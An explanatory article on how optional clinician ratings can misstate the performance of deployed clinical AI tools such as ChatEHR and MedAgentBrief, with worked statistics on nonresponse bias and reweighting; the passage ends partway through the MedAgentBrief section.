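# Selective clinician feedback in the monitoring of clinical AI: who responds and what the unrated cases hide

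## How optional ratings can misstate an AI tool's performance

Post-deployment monitoring is the continuing measurement of how an AI tool performs once it is in daily use at a hospital. Before release, developers test a tool on a fixed set of cases with known answers. Afterwards the patients change, staff find uses that nobody tested, and vendors replace the underlying model, so the hospital needs evidence that the tool still works. That evidence is hard to get for AI that writes free text, such as a summary of a patient's record or a draft discharge letter, because there is no set of correct answers to compare it with. Somebody with clinical training has to check the output against the record, and clinical time is expensive.

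Hospitals ask clinicians who already use an AI tool to rate its outputs through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, a short form, or a comment box. This costs almost nothing and can continue for as long as the tool is in use. Comments can also reveal faults that testers didn't think to look for. But feedback is optional, and most users don't give it most of the time. An output on which a clinician left a rating or comment is a rated case, and every other output is an unrated case. If a hospital reports 90 percent positive ratings, that figure describes only the rated cases, but patients are exposed to the unrated ones too. Nonresponse bias is the difference between the average over rated cases and the average over all cases.

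Another problem is that ratings measure perceived usefulness, and they reflect correctness only so far as users notice errors and care about them. The usual question is some version of "Was this useful?", which a clinician can answer without checking whether the output is correct. A clinician may find a fluent summary very useful even though it leaves out a drug allergy, or may see no use in a correct refusal to do something outside the tool's remit.

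### Two deployments with very different coverage

*ClinQueryAgent* (Boyle, Dranfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat tool with optional rating buttons. Staff at NHS general practices in Nottingham and Nottinghamshire, England, type a request such as "number of patients on semaglutide". The tool turns the request into a database query, written in logic that a clinician can read, and links to the results. Between June 2025 and February 2026, 128 people held 354 chats with it. They answered "Was this useful?" in 47 of those chats (13 percent), and 29 of the 47 ratings (62 percent) were positive.

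Boyle and colleagues analysed 14 negative ratings, although their own tally has 18. Six came from people who wanted something the tool was never built to do. Practice managers asked how to add a user or change permissions, and a receptionist asked to "speak to a human being". Those six ratings have no bearing on whether the tool finds the right patients. Another rating concerned a case where it found the wrong ones. A pharmacist asked how many patients were on PERT, meaning pancreatic enzyme replacement therapy, and the tool counted patients on pertuzumab, a cancer drug. Five of the 29 thumbs-up ratings came from chats in which the user never opened the results. These users may have checked the query's logic, but they had not seen the answer.

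Boyle and colleagues measured accuracy separately from the ratings. They went through the first 237 conversations, found 82 that opened with a clear request for patient data, and wrote a reference query for each. They then compared the patients the tool retrieved with those the reference query returned, using the F1 score, which combines the share of correct patients the tool found with the share of its retrieved patients who were correct. A perfect score is 1. Across three versions of the system, the average was 0.66 to 0.68 when the questions came one at a time. The similarity to the 62 percent of ratings that were positive is a coincidence, because F1 measures the overlap between lists of patients, while ratings reflect how people felt. Since only 82 of the 237 conversations opened with a clear data request, many of the unrated ones probably contained no query to judge, which matters when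 interpreting the response rate.

Every chat, rated or not, has a record of whether the user clicked through to the results. Users clicked in 83 percent of the chats they rated positively, 50 percent of those they rated negatively and 64 percent of those they didn't rate. If satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked at the same rates whether or not they left a rating, about 43 percent of the unrated chats left the user satisfied, well below the 62 percent among rated chats. But this estimate depends on very few clicks. If six of the 18 dissatisfied raters had clicked instead of nine, it would have been 62 percent, so the click data are not enough to judge the quality of the 307 unrated chats.

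A research team can get far more answers if it has few users and asks each of them every time. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent*, did this with ClinGeX, an AI agent that helps specialists judge, among other things, whether a genetic variant causes disease. For one month, 11 experienced professionals from five medical centres used the agent on tasks they chose. The researchers asked them to file a form for every analysis in which they used it, whether it had helped or hindered. The users filed 96 forms against 111 conversations, a ratio of 86.5 percent, with individual users ranging from 66.7 to 100 percent.

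Zheng and colleagues treat that ratio as a lower limit on coverage because one analysis could span several conversations. They did not read the conversations, to protect privacy, so nobody knows whether the remaining 15 were continuations of earlier analyses, casual tests, or analyses that went badly.

Worst-case bounds show how much unrated cases could change an average, by giving its lowest value if all of them were bad and its highest if all were good. ClinGeX's users fully or partly adopted its conclusion in 91 of the 96 analyses, or 95 percent. If all 15 remaining conversations were failures, the share would fall to 82 percent, and if all were successes, it would barely change. For ClinQueryAgent, the same calculation gives a positive share between 8 and 95 percent. At Stanford, clinicians rated only 1.6 percent of their interactions with a tool called ChatEHR, so the bounds span nearly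 the full range from 0 to 100 percent.

The ClinGeX result has weaknesses that a high response rate does not fix. The 11 users chose which tasks to bring to the agent. They also knew that the researchers stored each form with the sender's identifier, which may have encouraged politeness. The 95 percent adoption rate reflects users' judgment, so it does not show that 95 percent of the agent's conclusions were correct. On 223 benchmark cases with reference answers, the agent's own answers matched the reference 71.7 percent of the time. Those cases differed from the daily work and the scoring was strict, so this figure does not contradict the adoption rate.

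### When missing ratings do harm

Whether a low response rate makes an average wrong depends on why the ratings are missing, and statisticians distinguish three conditions.

Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a rating does not depend on the output or anything else about the case. For example, if the software shows a rating form after a randomly chosen tenth of outputs and everybody fills it in, 90 percent of the ratings are missing, but the rest are a fair sample.

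Ratings are *missing at random* if a case's chance of being rated depends only on information recorded for every case, such as the clinician's role. The name is confusing because this condition is weaker than every case having the same chance of being rated. Suppose nurses and physicians each receive 500 outputs. Because they use the tool for different tasks, 16 percent of the nurses' outputs are bad and 4 percent of the physicians' are, which makes 10 percent overall. Nurses rate a fifth of their outputs and physicians a twentieth, and within each profession good and bad outputs are equally likely to be rated. The hospital gets 100 ratings from nurses, 16 of them for bad outputs, and 25 from physicians, one of them for a bad output. The raw error rate is therefore 17 in 125, or 13.6 percent. The hospital can correct this by reweighting. If it counts each physician's rating four times as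 heavily as each nurse's, the rated set matches all cases on profession, and the estimate becomes 10 percent.

Ratings are *missing not at random* if the chance of a rating depends on the quality of the output, even after accounting for the recorded features. Suppose two physicians on the same ward ask for the same kind of summary. One finds an invented diagnosis and presses thumbs-down, while the other finds nothing wrong and moves on without rating. Their role, ward and task are identical, so reweighting on those features can't correct for the difference in whether they respond. With optional ratings, this kind of missingness is the main concern, and nobody can rule it out from the ratings alone, because that would require knowing the quality of the unrated outputs.

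### The size of the bias

The bias has an exact formula, and deriving it takes only a few lines. For each output, let Y be 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is good. Let R be 1 if a clinician rated it and 0 if nobody did. Write E for the average over all outputs. Then E(Y) is the true error rate and E(R) is the response rate. The product RY equals 1 only when an output is both bad and rated, so the error rate among rated cases is E(RY) / E(R). Subtracting the true rate gives

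bias = E(RY) / E(R) − E(Y) = [E(RY) − E(R) × E(Y)] / E(R) = Cov(R, Y) / E(R).

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of R and Y. It is positive when bad outputs receive more than their share of ratings and negative when they receive less. When it is zero, the bias is zero, however few people respond. The same formula holds if Y is a score from one to five. We assume for now that a rater who sees a bad output marks it as bad.

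The error rate among rated outputs can be far from the true rate. In a hypothetical example, a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, so its true error rate is 10 percent.

| Habit of the clinicians | Bad outputs rated | Good outputs rated | Response rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They mostly report faults | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 7.5% | 40% |
| They mostly give praise | 2 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 9.2% | 2.2% |

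Where clinicians mostly report faults, the covariance is 0.030 − 0.075 × 0.10 = 0.0225. Dividing by the response rate of 0.075 gives a bias of 30 percentage points, raising 10 percent to 40 percent. Where they mostly give praise, the covariance is 0.002 − 0.092 × 0.10 = −0.0072, and dividing by 0.092 gives a bias of about −8 points. A manager who saw only the ratings could shut the tool down in the first hospital and buy more licences in the second, although the tool is the same in both rows and the response rates are close.

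For a given true error rate, the apparent error rate depends only on the ratio between the share of bad outputs that clinicians rate and the share of good ones. In the fault-reporting hospital, clinicians rate 30 percent of bad outputs and 5 percent of good ones, a ratio of six to one. If a reminder campaign doubles both shares, to 60 and 10 percent, the response rate doubles to 15 percent but the apparent error rate stays at 40 percent. More ratings help only if they come disproportionately from the kind of case that clinicians had been rating less often.

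Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrites the formula in a way that separates the causes of the error. Let f be the response rate, σ the standard deviation of the outcome over all cases, and ρ the correlation between R and Y, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. Then

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

The factors represent data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The identity is algebraic and holds however people decide to respond. In the fault-reporting hospital, ρ is about 0.28, the middle term is 3.51 and σ is 0.3, and their product is the same 30 points.

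From this Meng derives an effective sample size: the number of cases in a simple random sample that would give the same mean squared error. To a close approximation it is

effective n = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ².

The 75 ratings in the fault-reporting hospital carry only as much information as a single output drawn at random, and the 92 ratings in the praising hospital carry as much as about 15. Meng illustrates the problem with the 2016 US presidential election, where a large opinion survey suggested a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, carry only as much information about Trump's share as a random sample of about 400.

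The error also grows relative to the margin of error as the number of cases increases. Measured in the standard errors of a random sample of equal size, it is ρ times the square root of N − 1, where N is the number of all cases. With a modest correlation of 0.05, the error in a pilot with 1,000 outputs is 1.6 standard errors, which could be due to chance. After a rollout with 100,000 outputs and the same response rate, the error is the same in percentage points but equals 16 standard errors, because the margin of error is narrower while the estimate is still wrong. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 2024 US election survey, compared with the results state by state. For Trump's share, the errors in the small samples from Vermont and Wyoming were within the usual two standard deviations, while those in states with the biggest samples,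 such as California and Texas, exceeded ten standard deviations.

A margin of error beside a monitoring dashboard's approval score can mislead if it ignores selection bias in which cases clinicians rate. More refined formulas do not necessarily solve this. Leslie Kish's conventional effective sample size allows for the extra variance caused by uneven weights, but the review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that it does not account for the selection bias that remains after weighting.

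ρ is the one term that a hospital cannot compute from its ratings. As Meng explains, everyone in the sample has R equal to 1, so the sample holds no direct information about how R varies with the outcome. Pollsters can learn ρ after an election from the official vote count, but a hospital has no equivalent count. To estimate ρ, it must check unrated outputs itself, for instance through a random audit, in which experts review randomly chosen cases.

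Some researchers think the framework is too strict. *Big data, big problems* (2021) defends a very large US survey on COVID-19 against critics who had used Meng's measure, the data defect correlation. It concedes that the survey overestimated vaccination rates, but argues that the survey was meant to catch sudden changes and that the measure does not help to judge whether a survey can do that. The argument also applies to hospitals, within limits. If a software update goes wrong and thumbs-down votes triple overnight, someone should investigate, whatever the level was before. But a change in ratings reflects a change in the tool only if clinicians' rating habits stay the same. Suppose the clinicians in the fault-reporting hospital tire of praising good outputs, and the share of those they rate falls from 5 to 2.5 percent. The apparent error rate then rises from 40 to 57 percent, although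 the tool has not changed.

### Why the response rate is a poor guide

Survey research suggests that a hospital cannot set a minimum response rate and trust any figure above it. Groves and Peytcheva (2008) compared response rate with bias for 959 estimates from 59 studies that had true values for both respondents and nonrespondents, and found very little correlation. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded from this and earlier work that there is no linear relationship that would let survey designers remove bias simply by raising response rates. The covariance formula makes this less surprising, because the response rate is only the denominator and the numerator can vary freely from one question to the next.

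Brick and Tourangeau, however, later used the same data to give each of the 59 surveys an average bias score. According to *response rates and responsive design* (2017), a blog on survey methods, those averages correlated more strongly with the response rate, although the result depended somewhat on how they were calculated. *Against All Odds*, a paper on falling response rates, cites Cornesse and Bosnjak's 2018 meta-analysis of 69 papers, which found that higher response rates were associated with less bias.

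These findings are compatible. A survey has a single response rate, but its bias differs from question to question, and the surveys in the Groves and Peytcheva data had about 16 questions each. Averaging across questions smooths out those differences, so a weaker general relationship between response rate and bias can appear. A hospital that monitors an AI tool usually asks only one question, "Was this useful?", and for single estimates the response rate predicted very little of the bias. A high response rate still helps because it narrows the worst-case bounds. At 13 percent, the bounds are so wide that how far the ratings can be trusted depends on who answered and why.

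### Why clinicians answer or stay silent

The most obvious reason clinicians leave outputs unrated is lack of time. Even a rating that takes one second is easy to skip when the next patient is waiting. The ratings lost this way bias the results only if busyness is related to output quality, which it probably is. Patients with long, tangled records keep clinicians busy, and one would also expect AI summaries of those records to contain more errors. If so, a disproportionate share of the ratings missing from busy days are for bad outputs, and the tool looks better than it is.

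Strength of feeling biases ratings differently, because clinicians have a reason to stop and rate an output that delights or annoys them, but not one that is merely adequate. Whether the ratings overstate or understate the tool's performance depends on which feeling is more common and which more reliably leads to a rating. This can change over the life of a tool, since early users may be enthusiasts who want it to succeed, and later ones may have had no choice about using it.

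People's roles affect whether they give feedback and what they give it about. In Nottinghamshire, practice managers made five of the six complaints about tasks outside the tool's remit. A single developer made three of the 12 complaints that Boyle and colleagues list individually. With so few ratings, one conscientious person can shift the score. Surveys of organisations have also found that more senior people respond less, so a hospital could lose the judgement of its most experienced doctors. A hospital can record the user's role for every case and reweight the ratings by role, but the correction works only if, within each role, good and bad outputs are equally likely to be rated.

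Clinicians can also correct an error without reporting it. A physician who finds the wrong dose in a draft letter can change it and sign. Once the letter is right, a thumbs-down would be extra work with no visible reward. If a tool's users behave like this, its ratings will come to resemble those of the praising hospital in the example, with an apparent error rate far below the true one. The edit does leave a trace in the software. Traces of use that need no form, like this one and the clicks in Nottinghamshire, are implicit feedback, and a hospital can collect them from people who never rate anything.

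The last reason is that the user saw no error. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, examined 6,233 medical chatbots that developers had built on ChatGPT and published in OpenAI's public store. About 91 percent had no rating. For the 1,000 most used, the researchers asked each chatbot a clinical question five times and scored the replies on four automated measures of accuracy and consistency. Neither positive nor negative reviews had any real correlation with the scores (coefficients between −0.04 and 0.07). The researchers infer that users rarely recognise or penalise clinical errors. That goes somewhat beyond the data, because positive and negative reviews both rose almost in step with the number of conversations and so mostly reflected traffic. The users were also members of the public, and clinicians should catch more errors.

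Clinicians also miss errors, and even a 100 percent response rate would not correct for this. Meng's identity holds only where the recorded values are reliable, and a thumbs-up on a wrong answer is a false value. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs with 100 bad ones, if clinicians rated every output but noticed only half of the errors, there would be no nonresponse bias, but the error rate calculated from the ratings would be 5 percent instead of the true 10 percent.

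## ChatEHR at Stanford: ratings on 1.6 percent of interactions

ChatEHR is a chat window inside the electronic health record at Stanford Medicine. A clinician opens a patient's chart, selects which parts of the record to include, and types a request such as "any recent chemotherapy for this patient?" A language model answers from that record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stanford opened the tool on September 9, 2025 to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A training video stressed the need to check answers before acting on them. By July 2026, the tool had more than 3,400 active users and had handled more than 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page.

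Each answer comes with optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, and a thumbs-down opens a text box for describing the error. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) used these ratings to train a program that predicts which answers clinicians will reject, counting a thumbs-up as an acceptance and a thumbs-down as a rejection. They do not name the system, but their description matches ChatEHR, and several of them also wrote the ChatEHR report.

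### From 74,729 interactions to 878 ratings

The logs cover 74,729 interactions between September 1, 2025 and April 11, 2026. Clinicians rated 1,196 of them. Unell and colleagues kept only the first question from each conversation, which left 985 ratings. They then dropped 80 with no recorded role, 16 with no recorded model or record length, and 11 from staff testing the system for weaknesses, leaving 878.

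Nearly all of the missing interactions were never rated, but the researchers also filtered out ratings of later questions, so the results describe only opening questions. Someone who gets a poor first answer may rephrase the question and rate only the second answer, and that rating is excluded.

Unell and colleagues write in their discussion that only 1.6 percent "of users" give explicit feedback, but the figure is a share of interactions (1,196 of 74,729). The share of people could be much higher or lower, because one person can leave many ratings. Shah and colleagues report that "roughly 5% of the users" gave feedback in the first three months. If they mean people, that is about 54 of the 1,075 who had completed the training. They are very unlikely to mean answers, because 5 percent of the 23,633 answers in that period would be about 1,180 ratings, almost as many as Unell and colleagues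 found in more than seven months. A few dozen people may therefore have supplied most of the early ratings. Unell and colleagues do not report how many people left ratings.

### Who rates and who rejects

Residents, who are doctors in specialist training, use ChatEHR often but rarely rate it. They left 21 of the 878 ratings (2.4 percent), although they were 151 of the 815 physicians, advanced practice providers, residents and fellows who tried the tool in the first three months (19 percent). Registered nurses rate a much larger share of their queries, and staff in primary care departments and inpatient units also rate more than average.

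Rejection varies a good deal between groups, as these figures from Unell and colleagues show:

| Group | Ratings | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All rated queries | 878 | 33.3% |
| Answers from GPT-4o mini | 324 | 46.6% |
| Answers from GPT-4.1 mini | 554 | 25.5% |
| Physicians | 346 | 32.9% |
| Registered nurses | 189 | 31.7% |
| Nurse practitioners | 142 | 16.9% |
| Patient flow coordinators | 48 | 68.8% |
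| Residents | 21 | 38.1% |
| Case management department | 26 | 65.4% |
| A cancer clinic in Pleasanton | 30 | 56.7% |
| A primary care clinic in San Jose | 61 | 18.0% |

Unell and colleagues describe physicians as rejecting more than average, but by their own count physicians are slightly below average. Nurses are also close to the average, so their readiness to rate has little effect on the overall rejection rate. The primary care clinic matters more because its low rejection rate pulls the overall rate down if the clinic rates more than its share of queries.

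In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. One physician complained that a summary had left out the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and admission for cardiogenic shock. Another called an answer "the worst example I've seen of false information being presented". Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians want more specific detail, while nurse practitioners may find a general summary enough. That is plausible, but the two groups may also have asked about different patients, or the physicians may have rated only the failures. With 10 and 40 ratings, one or two people could account for the whole difference.

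The gap between the two language models, both made by OpenAI, rests on far more ratings. It doesn't by itself show that GPT-4.1 mini is better, because the platform picks a model according to the length of the record, as Shah and colleagues explain, rather than at random. Length alone did not predict rejection in the study by Unell and colleagues, so it probably doesn't explain the gap, but the two models may also have had different users or tasks, or been used in different months.

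### Comparing rated and unrated cases on recorded features

A hospital can check whether its ratings are missing completely at random without collecting new data. The software already records features of every query, such as role, department, model and record length, and the hospital can compare how each feature is distributed among all queries and among rated ones. If residents ask 20 percent of the questions but leave 2 percent of the ratings, the chance of a rating depends on role, so the rated cases are not a simple random sample.

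Unell and colleagues made this comparison and judged the two distributions roughly aligned, apart from the roles and departments already mentioned. They left a careful analysis of the resulting bias to future work. The comparison is still useful because it identifies the groups whose opinions are missing. But a difference between the distributions biases the average only if rejection also varies with the feature on which they differ. The average can also be wrong even when the distributions match closely.

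The comparison cannot show whether clinicians rate good answers more or less often than bad ones. In each of two hypothetical hospitals, all roles and departments receive the same mix of answers and have the same rating habits, so the rated queries match all queries on every recorded feature.

Two hypothetical hospitals could both match Stanford's figures, a response rate of 1.6 percent and a rejection rate of 33.3 percent among rated answers, with very different rejection rates over all answers. In Hospital A, clinicians would reject 11 percent of answers if they had to give every one a thumbs up or thumbs down. They rate 4.8 percent of the answers they would reject and 1.2 percent of the others. In Hospital B, clinicians would reject 50 percent of answers. They rate about 1.1 percent of the answers they would reject and 2.1 percent of the others.

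### Reweighting by role

Reweighting can correct for the differences that the comparison does find. The following example uses the published ratings and invented shares of use. The share for residents and fellows is based on their use of Scout, a similar tool at Duke University's health system. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout and calls ChatEHR its closest published analogue. Residents and fellows ran 22,691 of Scout's 80,465 tasks, or 28 percent.

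| Role | Ratings | Share rejected | Share of ratings | Share of use (invented) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 346 | 32.9% | 39.4% | 40% | 1.02 |
| Registered nurses | 189 | 31.7% | 21.5% | 10% | 0.46 |
| Nurse practitioners | 142 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Residents and fellows | 60 | 30.0% | 6.8% | 28% | 4.10 |
| Everyone else | 141 | 53.9% | 16.1% | 10% | 0.62 |

The hospital first calculates the rejection rate within each role. It then looks up each role's share of all queries in the logs and divides that by the role's share of the ratings, which gives the weight. Each rating from a resident or fellow now counts about four times, and each rating from a registered nurse counts less than half. Finally, the hospital adds up the rejection rates, each multiplied by the role's share of use:

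0.40 × 32.9 + 0.10 × 31.7 + 0.12 × 16.9 + 0.28 × 30.0 + 0.10 × 53.9 = 32.2 percent.

With these shares, correcting for the uneven response of different roles moves the estimate by only about one point, from 33.3 to 32.2 percent. The remaining bias could still be large. If residents click only when an answer annoys them, reweighting makes the estimate worse by multiplying their complaints by four.

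The correction also depends heavily on very few ratings. Residents and fellows rejected 18 of 60 answers, but by chance alone their true rejection rate could be anywhere from about 20 to 42 percent. Because this group makes up 28 percent of use in the example, that uncertainty alone could move the final estimate across a range of about six percentage points.

Reweighting by model could change the estimate more than reweighting by role. The estimate would be 30 percent if GPT-4.1 mini had produced 80 percent of all answers, and 36 percent if it had produced half. These shares are also invented, but Stanford can find the real ones in its logs.

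The 878 ratings are too few to adjust for role, department and model at once by weighting each combination. Unell and colleagues record 17 roles, 129 departments and two models, which makes 4,386 possible combinations. Most have no ratings, so there is nothing to weight. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) lists the standard alternatives. With inverse probability weighting, the analyst estimates each query's chance of receiving a rating and divides by it, so ratings from people who seldom rate count for more. With outcome regression, the analyst uses the rated queries to predict reactions to the rest. A doubly robust estimate combines these methods and remains valid if either the model of who rates or the model of who rejects is correct. All of these methods handle empty groups by assuming that similar groups behave similarly, and all still require the ratings to be missing at random.

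### How far a small correlation can shift the estimate

Meng's identity shows how much damage the remaining selection could do. At a response rate of 1.6 percent, the term √((1 − f) / f) is 7.84. If clinicians would reject about a third of all answers, the standard deviation σ is 0.47. A correlation of 0.05 between rating and rejecting then produces an error of

0.05 × 7.84 × 0.47 = 0.18,

or about 18 percentage points. A correlation of 0.01 produces an error of about 4 points.

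These figures use σ for the rated answers, but the identity is defined with the standard deviation over all answers, which depends on the unknown rejection rate. Solving the equation for that rate gives slightly different results. If the correlation were 0.05, clinicians would reject about 18 percent of all answers, and if it were −0.05, about 53 percent. For correlations of 0.01 and −0.01, the rates would be about 30 and 37 percent.

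Differences in rating habits too small for anyone on a ward to notice can produce such correlations. The correlation reaches 0.05 if clinicians rate 2.9 percent of the answers they would reject and 1.3 percent of those they would accept. For 0.01, the shares are 1.8 and 1.5 percent. At a correlation of 0.05, all 1,196 ratings carry as much information as six or seven answers drawn at random. At 0.01, they carry as much as about 160. By contrast, the conventional margin of error for 878 ratings is about three points either way, which would make the 33.3 percent look quite precise.

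Reweighting increases the middle term when the weights are uneven. In Meng's extension of the identity to weighted averages, this term becomes √((1 − f + CV²) / f), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In the example, CV² is 0.75, so the term grows from 7.84 to 10.4. The weights must therefore lower the correlation by at least a quarter to reduce the overall error.

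### A rising rejection rate and vanishing praise

The published counts show that the rejection rate among the rated answers that Unell and colleagues analysed rose from about 27 percent in the first 12 weeks to 39 percent in the following 19. A manager who saw this on a dashboard would probably suspect that the tool had become worse.

However, the number of thumbs-downs fell slightly, from about ten a week to about nine, while thumbs-ups halved, from about 27 to 14. Use of the tool grew in the meantime. Shah and colleagues counted 23,633 answers by December 1, or about 2,000 a week. If Unell and colleagues count interactions in the same way, there were about 51,000 more by April 11, or about 2,700 a week. So clinicians left fewer ratings of both kinds relative to use, and the drop was much steeper for thumbs-ups.

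The simplest explanation is that the novelty wore off and people stopped giving a thumbs-up to answers they had come to expect. But the same figures could arise if the answers got worse while people grew tired of rating them. The ratings alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but a check that includes unrated answers could help.

Shah and colleagues made such a check for the early months, using another language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare summaries with the patients' records. In July 2025, during the pilot, 447 summaries contained an average of 2.49 claims each that the record did not support. After the launch, the researchers sampled 10 percent of conversations up to December 1. The 719 summaries in that sample averaged 2.33 unsupported claims, and half contained at least two. Quality on this measure held steady through the launch, but the check ended before most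 of the period when the rejection rate was higher.

The automated check can mark a true claim as unsupported, because the checking model receives only the passages that a search retrieves from the record, and the search may miss the relevant note. The check also doesn't measure whether a summary was useful. Still, repeating it for December to April would show whether unsupported claims had become more common, without relying on clinicians to submit ratings.

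### A classifier trained only on rated queries

Unell and colleagues mainly wanted to predict, before the language model answers, how likely the clinician is to reject the answer. The system could then display a warning, run extra checks or decline to answer. Their classifier is a logistic regression, a standard method that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. The inputs are the user's role, the department, the language model and an embedding of the query, which is a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.

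The researchers trained the classifier on the first eight weeks of ratings and used the next four to choose its inputs and settings. They then tested it on the remaining 19 weeks, one week at a time. After each test, they added that week's ratings to the training data and retrained it.

They measured its performance mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the classifier gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen rejected query than to a randomly chosen accepted one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier reached 0.719 (95 percent confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767). The AUROC was 0.618 with the query's embedding alone and 0.715 with role, department and model but no information about the query. Nearly all of the predictive power therefore came from who was asking, where they worked and which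 model answered.

The classifier's usefulness depends on where the hospital sets the cutoff. At the strictest cutoff, it flagged 25 of the 427 test queries, and clinicians had rejected 22 of those answers. It missed the other 146 rejections. At the loosest cutoff, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but flagged 415 of the 427 queries, which is almost the same as putting a warning on every answer.

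All the training queries and all 427 test queries were rated cases, so the classifier's accuracy is unknown for the other 98 percent of queries, which make up most of what it would handle in use. It learns the chance of rejection *given that the clinician leaves a rating*. A department can therefore look high-risk merely because its staff are more likely to rate answers they would reject than answers they would accept. Case management staff rejected 65 percent of the answers they rated. They would produce the same figure if they would reject only 20 percent of all answers but were about 7.5 times as likely to rate those as the rest. The classifier would then flag their queries too often.

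Precision, the share of flagged queries that clinicians would reject, also depends on how common rejection is. In the test, precision was 88 percent at the strictest cutoff. If Stanford clinicians would reject 11 percent of all answers, as in the invented Hospital A, and the classifier flagged the same fractions of rejected and accepted queries as in the test, precision would fall to 59 percent.

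AUROC is less sensitive to selective rating, because it compares rejected with accepted queries and does not depend on how many there are of each. If clinicians rated rejected answers more often but otherwise at random, the AUROC would stay the same. It can change if the rated rejections differ in kind from the unrated ones, for instance because almost none of the ratings come from residents or because clinicians rate only the most annoying failures. Both are likely here, but it is hard to guess whether the true AUROC is above or below 0.719.

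Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier human decision determines which cases have a known outcome. At Stanford, that decision is the clinician's choice to rate an interaction. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces a closely related problem in medicine to Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on verification bias, which arises when only selected patients receive the definitive test for a disease. It also cites Corbin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that testing a clinical model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially distort its estimated performance.

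*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) evaluates predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whose recovery doctors can observe. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients with a known outcome and experts' judgements for the rest. Stanford could similarly ask clinicians to review unrated queries. An outside reviewer may not react as the original user did, because a cardiologist and a nurse practitioner may want different things from the same summary. The reviewer should therefore at least share the original user's role.

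A statistical alternative is to treat the missing labels as uncertain quantities. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) does this to derive the average and spread of measures such as AUROC. But with more than 98 percent of the labels missing, the result would mostly reflect the analyst's assumptions about them.

### The remedies that the researchers propose

Unell and colleagues acknowledge that people who give feedback may differ from those who don't, that they cannot fully describe the resulting bias from observational data, and that the rated queries may over-represent strong reactions. They also note that the small number of ratings limits what the classifier can learn and that all the data come from one medical center. They suggest that future researchers seek more feedback from groups that rarely respond, study why people stay silent, and develop methods that use the unrated queries.

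More feedback from residents would make reweighting by role much steadier, since 21 ratings are too few to represent them. But the bias would remain if residents still chose which answers to rate. To remove it, the software would have to pick queries at random, and residents would have to respond to nearly all of them. Interviews with people who never rate could show whether they are satisfied, busy or unaware of the icons, which would suggest the direction of the bias but not its size. The 73,533 unrated interactions show what clinicians asked and what the tool answered, but not how the clinicians reacted. Any method that relies on them has to assume that people who rated and people who didn't would react alike to similar answers.

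Shah and colleagues say that, until better automated methods are ready, they "sample users for ongoing feedback". If Stanford chooses those users at random and most of them reply about specific answers, it could compare their replies with the voluntary thumbs ratings from the same weeks. It could then directly estimate the correlation, which it cannot do from the voluntary ratings alone.

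## MedAgentBrief at Stanford: discharge summaries that were used and those that were not

Unlike ChatEHR's logs, the records for MedAgentBrief, another Stanford tool, give a rough sign of what clinicians thought of the outputs they left unrated, because they show whether the physician used the tool's text.

MedAgentBrief drafts the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary where a patient's next doctors can read what happened during the stay. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a ten-week pilot that began on August 1, 2025 in a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital in California. The unit's 11 physicians were hospitalists, who specialise in treating hospital inpatients. Each night the system wrote a new draft for every patient and emailed it to the physician with a feedback form. Physicians could use the draft, edit it or ignore it.

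In the method described in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a first draft from the admission note and the latest progress note. It then goes through the other progress notes in chronological order, adding important information and tagging each new statement with its source. A final step checks for claims that the notes do not support.

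By October 11 the system had written 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges. Physicians used AI text in the final summary for 219 of those discharges, or 57 percent. The tool stayed in routine use for another six months, until Stanford switched it off ahead of a similar product from its electronic records vendor.

### What the 100 ratings covered

Physicians gave feedback on 100 summaries, judging how likely each was to harm the patient if left unedited and how severe the harm would be. They saw no potential for harm in 88, potential for mild harm in 11 (unlikely to occur in nine of them), and likely moderate harm in one. Nobody reported potential for severe harm. Stanford University puts the number with potential for mild harm at 21, but the ratings would then add up to 110.

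Physicians also noted omissions in 25 summaries, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations (invented content) in two. They judged only 12 summaries to have any potential for harm, so they must have considered at least 13 of the 25 with omissions harmless. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the missing content was typically about plans for stable chronic conditions, doubts about a diagnosis, or details that deserved more emphasis. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) adds that many omissions were of events after the overnight draft, or of laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes.

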